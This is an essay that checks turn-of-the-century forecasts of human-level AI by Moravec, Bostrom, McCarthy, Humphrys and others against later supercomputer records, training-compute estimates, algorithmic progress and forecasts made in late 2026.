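Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10^14 before 2030. Many people in the semiconductor industry thought the doubling would stop well before then. In 1996 major articles warned that it might have only a decade left, because the smallest features on a chip were approaching 0.1 micrometres, where electrons start to leak through barriers. Moravec answered that engineers had written similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when features were approaching 3 micrometres, and that the industry had overcome every obstacle they listed and then sped up. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain the end is near, but it doesn't show that the next warning will also be wrong. Moravec also pointed out that laboratories already had devices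 that exploited the leaking electrons, and he expected manufacturers to start using them in about ten years.

Bostrom was more cautious about Moore's law, which he called merely an observed regularity that could stop at any time. He still used it, along with an IBM project, to estimate when the best supercomputer would match the brain's estimated computing power. IBM announced in December 1999 that it would spend $100 million over five years on Blue Gene, a computer for studying how proteins fold. According to Peterson's *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (1999), it would perform more than 10^15 operations per second, 500 times as many as any existing machine.

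Bostrom assumed that Blue Gene would be ready around 2005 and that speeds would then double every two years. Going from 10^15 to 10^17 is a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, which would take just over 13 years. He therefore wrote that the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate "before 2019", and added a few years for AI researchers to get access to one.

This date was optimistic mostly because of IBM's plan. If Bostrom had started from the 2000 figure of 10^13 and used the same doubling time, he would have got late 2026. On the day IBM announced the plan, Clark (1999) wrote in *Blue Gene*, a mailing list post, that a 500-fold gain would take 15 years under Moore's law and that IBM was promising it in five.

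### When the supercomputers got there

The records since 2000 make it possible to check these dates:

| Date | Fastest machine | Operations per second | Threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | ASCI White | 4.9 × 10^12 | |
| November 2002 | Earth Simulator | 3.6 × 10^13 | |
| March 2005 | BlueGene/L, half built | 1.35 × 10^14 | Lower brain estimate |
| November 2005 | BlueGene/L, doubled in size | 2.8 × 10^14 | |
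| November 2007 | BlueGene/L, expanded again | 4.8 × 10^14 | |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | Speed planned for Blue Gene |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | Upper brain estimate |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | |

IBM installed BlueGene/L at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. When the enlarged machine topped the list in November 2005, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is what Moravec's estimate implies. But nobody used it to imitate a person; according to LLNL's announcement, it helped maintain America's nuclear weapons without nuclear tests, the kind of work Moravec had predicted for such machines.

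Even after its last expansion, in 2007, BlueGene/L reached less than half of the speed IBM had planned. Another IBM computer, Roadrunner, was the first to reach 10^15. It did so in June 2008, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*, about three years later than Bostrom had assumed. The record then grew faster than he had assumed, rising 119-fold in ten years and doubling about every 17 months. TOP500 (2018) put Summit at 1.22 × 10^17 in June 2018, about six months before Bostrom's date. His date held because his starting point was too early and his doubling time too long, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

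By then the owners of the record machine, Summit, wanted to use it for AI. ORNL's *New DOE System Named No. 1 on Latest TOP500 List* describes it as an "artificial intelligence and deep learning behemoth". Bostrom's allowance of a few years for access also looks about right, given the training of GPT-4 discussed below.

The speed came from using more processors and making each one faster, not from the exotic devices Moravec had hoped for. LineShine, a Chinese machine, has 13.8 million processor cores (TOP500, 2026), about 1,700 times as many as ASCI White, and each is about 270 times as fast. If the number of processors had stayed the same, the record speed would have doubled only about every three years. Only programs that can divide their work among millions of processors can use the extra speed.

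The gap in energy hasn't closed either. LineShine uses 42 megawatts, as much as about two million brains at 20 watts each. By Moravec's estimate, its speed equals that of 22,000 brains, so the brain still does about 100 times as much computing for the same energy, or about 100,000 times as much by Bostrom's upper estimate.

The Top500 list no longer includes the largest computers. Growth in performance at the top of the list has slowed since 2018 to a doubling about every 23 months, and only 27 new systems entered in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying most of the hardware for their own data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the two biggest sites at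 about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 AI processors. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision that is sufficient for neural networks. Together the two sites could do about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to 20,000 brains by the upper estimate and 20 million by the lower.

### The thousand-dollar brain

Moravec's prediction about home computers has also come true, at least for speed. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080, a graphics card for computer games, at $999. It can do about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision and about twice as many, or roughly 10^14, at the lower precision used for neural networks. A good PC in 2000 could do 10^9, so speed has grown about 100,000-fold in roughly 25 years, as a doubling time of 18 months implies. The card needs a computer around it, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 by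 2025, enough for the card and most of the rest of the computer. The card is still about a thousand times too slow to meet Bostrom's upper estimate.

Memory has not kept up with speed. Moravec thought a computer as fast as the brain should have 100 million megabytes of memory, and the RTX 5080 has 16,000. Bostrom had written that speed rather than memory seemed to be the limiting factor. That was reasonable in 2000, but memory is now the limit for anyone who wants to run a large language model at home. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos might have ten trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 600 RTX 5080s.

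### What learning costs

All of these comparisons concern running compute. The brain also had to learn what it knows, and so does a machine. A large training run in the mid-2020s took about 10^26 operations. At the two brain estimates and the speeds of 2000, the same number of operations would take:

| Machine or brain | Operations per second | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, upper estimate | 10^17 | 32 years |
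| Brain, lower estimate | 10^14 | 32,000 years |
| Best supercomputer of 2000 | 10^13 | 320,000 years |
| Good personal computer of 2000 | 10^9 | 3.2 billion years |

The first row is 10^26 divided by 10^17, or a billion seconds. A training run therefore takes about as much computation as one person's brain performs by the age of 32 if Bostrom's upper estimate is right, or as a thousand brains perform in that time if Moravec's is.

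Neither comparison is quite fair. A brain spends much of its activity on seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so only part of those 32 years of computation goes into learning. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop, and a count that starts at birth leaves this out. Moravec thought the inherited part was small because the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons. He concluded that people learn most of the detail. He was right about the detail, but a short set of genetic instructions can still make learning much easier, as a good network design does for a machine.

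The gap in 2000 is much larger if training is counted. By the brain estimates, the best supercomputer of 2000 was too slow by a factor of between 10 and 10,000. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a computer has to perform about 1.2 × 10^19 per second, over a million times as many as that supercomputer could. A million is about 20 doublings, so Moore's law would have closed this larger gap in about 2030 if speed doubled every 18 months, or about 2040 if it doubled every two years.

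The gap closed sooner. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates to have used more than 10^26 operations (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Lower precision is part of the reason, but higher spending is a bigger part. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Data on AI Models* reports that spending on the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year and has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Moravec had doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating a person. One data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $35 billion, 1,750 times as much.

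### Estimating a training run from outside

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so these totals are estimates, some much more reliable than others. The most reliable method is to count the arithmetic operations. For each word or piece of a word in its training text, a network does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10^23.

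Another way to estimate the computation used to train GPT-4 is to count the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so 25,000 of them could do at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they worked at a third of their maximum speed, they did about 2 × 10^25 operations in total. At that rate, within five years of Summit, they were performing about 2.6 × 10^18 operations per second, 26 times Bostrom's upper estimate.

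When a developer reveals neither the size of a model nor the number of chips, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's test scores. This method assumes that all developers get about the same performance from the same compute, so it overestimates the compute of a developer that trains unusually efficiently. Epoch AI marks its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

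| Model | Training compute | Time for a brain at 10^17 | Time for a brain at 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 5 weeks | 100 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 6 years | 6,000 years |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5 × 10^25 | 16 years | 16,000 years |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025), speculative | 1.5 × 10^26 | 48 years | 48,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 160 years | 160,000 years |

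By Moravec's figure, training GPT-3 took more computation than a person's brain does in a long life. GPT-3 was clearly far from human-level, so on this figure machines must learn much less efficiently than people. By Bostrom's upper figure, GPT-3 had used only as much computation as a five-week-old baby, and models didn't reach an adult's total until about 2025. Someone who believed that figure could have attributed GPT-3's failings to too little training. The training totals can't show which figure is right, because that depends on how many of the brain's signals do useful work.

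### Train once, copy many times

Moravec saw that training a program and running it would need different machines. His example was Sphinx II, a speech recogniser demonstrated in 1992 by a group at Carnegie Mellon, which could follow speakers it had never heard before. It had learned to do this from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Training such a program took months or years, but every customer's copy came fully trained, whereas each animal has to learn for itself.

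The factory supercomputer he imagined for training robots would run 1,000 times as fast as a robot's own 10^14 operations per second, so it would do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is about a thirtieth of 10^26 and a seventh of what was used to train GPT-4. The way he imagined training was closer to what happened than any comparison of a supercomputer with a single brain was.

Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Large models in 2026 use only some of their weights for each word, and the LessWrong commenter guessed that the largest models use 0.8 to 1.2 trillion weights at a time. At two operations per weight, 1.2 trillion weights need 2.4 × 10^12 operations for each word or piece of a word. A model that produces ten of these a second, about as fast as a person reads, needs 2.4 × 10^13 operations per second, and one that produces 40 needs about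 10^14. If the guess is roughly right, the largest models run on about as much computing power as Moravec thought was needed to match a brain.

This also answers Moravec's question about who would tie up an expensive machine to make an artificial person. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who can afford to train one already owns enough hardware to run many copies. A computer that can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days can afterwards run about 100,000 copies of a model that needs 10^14 operations per second. Moravec had weighed the machine's cost against the work of only one copy. Bostrom had noted in 2000 that an extra copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it, and that such minds could soon exist in great numbers. But he expected the hardware to become just fast enough for one mind and then to improve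 from there.

The cost of running those copies has also fallen much faster than Moore's law implies. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of language model performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a 100,000-fold fall would take a little over five years instead of 25. Chips don't improve nearly that fast, so most of the saving must come from better programs.

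## Whether machines or ideas were missing, and how distant the goal seemed

Around 2000, people disagreed about whether slow computers or poor programs were holding AI back, and their forecasts depended on which they blamed. Those who blamed the computers could estimate a date for human-level AI from how quickly computers were improving, but those who blamed the programs had no comparable trend to extrapolate.

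### The case against the machines

Moravec's evidence came from computer vision, where he could compare what programs had achieved at different speeds:

| Speed | What vision programs could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable things, such as roads |
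| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly a projection. Programs that could find a part in a full bin already existed, so only faster computers were missing. Moravec says the programs took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would run in 3.6 seconds.

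The other rows are harder to interpret, because by the time faster computers came, programmers had also learned more about vision. But Moravec noticed that speed affected which ideas were useful. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully trimmed by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable numbers that a learning program set them better than overworked programmers could. Software for reading print developed in the same way. The good programs of the late 1980s, at 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

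AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which Moravec rated as barely the power of an insect. Bostrom called the hardware of the 1960s and 1970s "pitifully inadequate" and wrote that the early efforts could not possibly have succeeded with less processing power than a cockroach has. If he was right, we can infer little about the researchers' ideas from their failure. But "could not possibly" is too strong, because it assumes that a program needs about as much computing power as the brain it is meant to match.

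### The case against the programs

McCarthy thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* still contained this opinion when he revised it in 2007. Most AI laboratories in the 1970s used computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS, so McCarthy believed that about 1 MIPS was enough for a job that Moravec thought needed 100 million.

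He argued that programs already had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities depended on what their designers understood well enough to program. He thought this explained why programs could do some things that children don't learn until their teens but not some things that two-year-olds can do.

Moravec explained the same pattern differently. He compared human abilities to a landscape and the progress of computers to a flood slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and memorising facts are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. People are best at what their ancestors needed to survive, so a computer needs enormous power to compete with them at those things. People are so bad at arithmetic that even a feeble computer can beat them. The pattern fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

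Arnall (2003) reports in *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought software was lagging behind hardware. Chips kept getting faster, but engineers did not seem to write much better programs for them, which Lanier called the "great shame" of computer science.

### Arnall's conclusion and where it came from

In a survey of nanotechnology, AI and robotics for the Greenpeace Environmental Trust, Alexander Arnall of Imperial College London concluded that "we will not see full AI in our lives". He saw no obvious way to get from the robots and brittle software of the time to human-level intelligence. He thought it would take a long series of conceptual breakthroughs, and that it was very hard to predict when these would come.

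Arnall took this conclusion almost word for word from a talk that Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, had given in Cambridge six years earlier. Humphrys (1997), in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, wrote that "there is no obvious way of getting from here to there", called for the same long series of breakthroughs and ended with "we won't see full AI in our lives". Arnall cites him nearby for other points but names nobody for this one. In the foreword, Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, presented the need for these breakthroughs as the view of many researchers. Someone who read all three texts might mistake them for three independent conclusions. Humphrys was not alone in his view, though, since McCarthy also said that most researchers thought AI needed fundamental new ideas.

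Humphrys compared AI with physics before Newton and imagined that the field might have "a good one or two hundred years left to run", an estimate that Arnall left out. He also thought robots would need a culture of their own, because human intelligence developed among millions of people who talked to one another. But he thought robots couldn't develop one because "the planet is already full". He expected researchers to work their way up from insects to dogs and then get stuck at about the level of *Homo erectus*.

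*The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (Humphrys, 2000), the outline of a later talk, suggests that most of our intelligence resides in our culture, including other people, our books and our machines. This is a good argument against expecting much from a robot raised alone in a laboratory, but a weaker one against language models, since they learn from our books.

Arnall's reasoning also has a gap. If nobody can predict when the breakthroughs will come, they might take twenty years rather than two centuries. McCarthy drew the more careful conclusion that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 2000, Bostrom had similarly admitted that it was hard to say how long the software would take, but added that this was equally a problem for anyone confident that AI would remain out of reach for a very long time.

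### Dates from hardware

Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030, and machines to master even the human skills hardest to automate by around 2050. He knew that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at this and thought a few centuries more believable. He replied that they were judging by decades in which AI programs had been limited to 1 MIPS of computing power.

Kurzweil's forecast also depended on neuroscience. Arnall quotes his 2001 prediction that within 30 years people would understand the brain well enough to have "templates of intelligence" for developing strong AI, by which he meant human-level AI. Most people associate him with the date 2029. Erik Larson, a language-processing specialist, says in FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* that when he first read this date he thought "maybe", since it was 30 years away. By 2005 he thought it impossible without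 a major unexpected breakthrough.

Bostrom likewise thought that researchers could copy the brain if they found no other way to write the software. Neuroscientists already had reasonably good models of the early stages of vision, and he expected them to work upwards from there. Researchers might also scan a frozen brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it, without anyone understanding how it thought. He argued that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years, but did not claim that either method would succeed by a certain date.

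Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, put very little weight on extrapolating from hardware. Computers had probably long matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and worked with others to build a home. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of the software, but the number always seemed to be a guess.

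### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in typed conversation. Each man staked $10,000, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor could imagine a machine winning a quiz show, because that takes stored facts, but he doubted that one could match human imagination or convincingly discuss experiences it had never had.

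They agreed on an unusually demanding version of the test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. To pass, the computer must be taken for a person by at least two judges. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

Language models have passed much easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. That supports Kurzweil, but a model might keep up a character for five minutes and contradict itself during the second hour. Kapor can't win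 before the deadline at the end of 2029.

### What researchers expected

Surveys from the 2000s gave very different answers. The table also includes an earlier and a later one for comparison:

| Year | Who answered | What they had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | British and American computer scientists | Human-level computing systems | Roughly split between 20 years, 50 years and longer |
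| 2005 | Contributors to conferences on combining new technologies | Enough computing power and knowledge to build the equivalent of a brain | Median of 2085 |
| 2006 | People at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting | Computers that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years: 41%; never: 41% |
| 2009 | People at a conference on AGI | A machine that passes the Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 (median) |
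| 2014 | Some of the 100 most cited living AI scientists | A machine that does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2050 (median) |

The surveys asked different questions of different people. Someone who goes to a conference on AGI is likely to think AGI is feasible. Some who answered "never" in 2006 may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Muehlhauser considered the 2014 survey the only one that had asked AI scientists in general and chosen them by an objective criterion. Even in that survey, estimates of when the chance would reach 50% had a standard deviation of 110 years.

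He also noticed that the typical forecast slipped by about a year every year, so human-level AI was always 10 to 50 years away. He suspected that people with no idea of the date chose this range because anything sooner seemed unreasonable and anything later overconfident. The surveys don't independently support the hardware forecasts either, because many of the experts had probably read Moravec or Kurzweil.

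Robin Hanson reported in 2012 that when he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, the rest would take 180 to 380 years. This is close to Humphrys's guess, but it assumes that money, computers and ideas would keep coming at the same rate.

In 2003 Arnall wrote that no industry had found a strong motive for developing strong AI. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's explanation of what changed. Once a laboratory program is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a great deal of money, which attracts more investment in research. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

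### Credit for machines and credit for ideas

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified recipe for modern AI. Developers build a large computer, use it to train a model to predict a huge body of text, and then apply other techniques to bring out the model's abilities. The first step fits Moravec's emphasis on computing power.

Pachocki measures this first stage of training, called pretraining, by the logarithmic penalty from Solomonoff's guarantee, averaged over the words or word pieces in text the model hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability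 the models gave the right word rose only from 37% to 40% and then to 45%.

The list resembles Moravec's table of vision programs, since new abilities appear at each level. But better methods, as well as more computing, reduce the penalty. Pachocki also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so even someone with a perfect forecast of computing power could not have known when a machine would be able to prove theorems.

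By 2022 the machines were already available, but the ideas for using them were still missing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT's release, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and vast amounts of text were available in digital form, so companies could quickly use both to train language models. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

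Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much the ideas contributed. They used 1,324 results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the choice of training data. Comparing large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That rise allows ln F to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, developers need only about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same level.

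This figure is very uncertain. It comes from three generations of Meta's models, which give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. But it fits the other evidence fairly well. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods account for about 0.3 of this. Growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at fivefold a year, accounts for another 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. On these figures, better methods and more compute contributed about equally.

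More recent figures favour ideas. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing the same kind of data for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with their overall capability on an index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining penalty (lower is better) | Capability |
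|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was larger and the best of the four models at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing.

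Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing, so some of these gains might have come from using it at a different stage. But backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, already covers reinforcement learning, so that can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have dominated recent progress, although he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

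McCarthy was right that new ideas were missing, but many of the ideas that worked were ways to use enormous amounts of computing power. He had written that many processors made programming awkward and offered no advantage except speed. Modern neural networks succeeded partly because developers can divide the computation among thousands of processors.

### Today's methods on the machines of 2000

A computer from 2000 can run a small modern language model. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran such models on a Windows 98 PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A network with 260,000 weights, trained on simple children's stories, produced 39 pieces of text a second. One with 15 million weights produced about one a second. A general-purpose model with a billion weights took 108 seconds for each piece, so an answer of 100 pieces would have taken three hours.

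The fastest supercomputer of 2000, ASCI White, could probably have run GPT-3 fast enough for a conversation if someone had brought the finished weights back to that year. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word). ASCI White could perform about 10^13 operations a second, enough for nearly 30 tokens a second at full efficiency. It also had about 6 terabytes of memory, more than enough for GPT-3's weights.

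Training GPT-3 on that machine would have taken about 950 years. But developers have since found far more efficient ways to train models. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers race to train a small model to predict text as well as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019, always on eight H100 processors. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

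Eight H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second, can do at most 2.2 × 10^19 operations in 45 minutes and about 10^18 in two minutes. The supercomputer would have needed up to 25 days for the older method and little more than a day for the newer one. A good personal computer would have needed about 30 years even for the newer method. So if its researchers had known how, a laboratory with the best machine of 2000 could have trained a model that wrote fairly grammatical English.

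Whether that supercomputer could train GPT-3 is more doubtful, because doing so in a year would require methods about a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020. Four years of sixfold annual gains would be enough in theory, since 6^4 is 1,296. But Ho and colleagues couldn't test whether the gains are the same for small training runs as for large ones, and nobody has shown a thousandfold gain for a model like GPT-3.

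An experiment with a much older network suggests that knowledge alone brings limited improvement. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Training took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on his laptop. Using methods invented after 1989, he cut the network's errors by about 60% without enlarging it or giving it more examples. To do much better, he would have needed more data and computing power.

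No demonstration supports McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s. At 1 MIPS, the billion-weight model would have taken over half an hour for each piece of text, and its weights would not have fitted in any memory of the time. He could still be right, because he was talking about a program that nobody had written.

### Can anyone timetable ideas?

Humphrys had said that conceptual breakthroughs were very difficult to timetable, but the speedrun shows that people can partly predict small ones. Its 33-fold improvement came in 82 steps, averaging about 4% each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A 33-fold improvement equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so at that rate it would have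 taken about 5,600 hours, less than three years of full-time work for one person.

Major new ideas can still make forecasts wrong. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as of September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models such as o1 arrived at that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence on three of four measures that progress sped up, and also attributes this to reasoning models.

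AI systems now help produce the ideas. McCarthy thought an AI might eventually improve itself by thinking about AI, but that programs at the time weren't good enough to start. METR tested six models on an already highly optimised version of the speedrun. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many were not very original.

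These are small gains, but the leading laboratories have stronger models and run many more of them. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research. Pachocki thinks that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

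### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts for general AI still differ by more than twenty years. According to a report on Digg, in November 2026 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can.

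Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. As one test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years, close to Kurzweil's date of 2029.

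The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) 2047, both assuming that it happens before 2100. Without that assumption, the dates could only be later.

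The disagreement comes partly from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI released GPT-6 and before that autumn's major AI proofs in mathematics. Legg and Hassabis also see unreleased models, though people who have spent their careers building AGI may be inclined to think it is close. The definitions also differ a great deal. A machine that did everything an ordinary office worker can do with a computer might satisfy Legg in 2027, but it would still fail the panel's test if one psychotherapist in ten was better than it.
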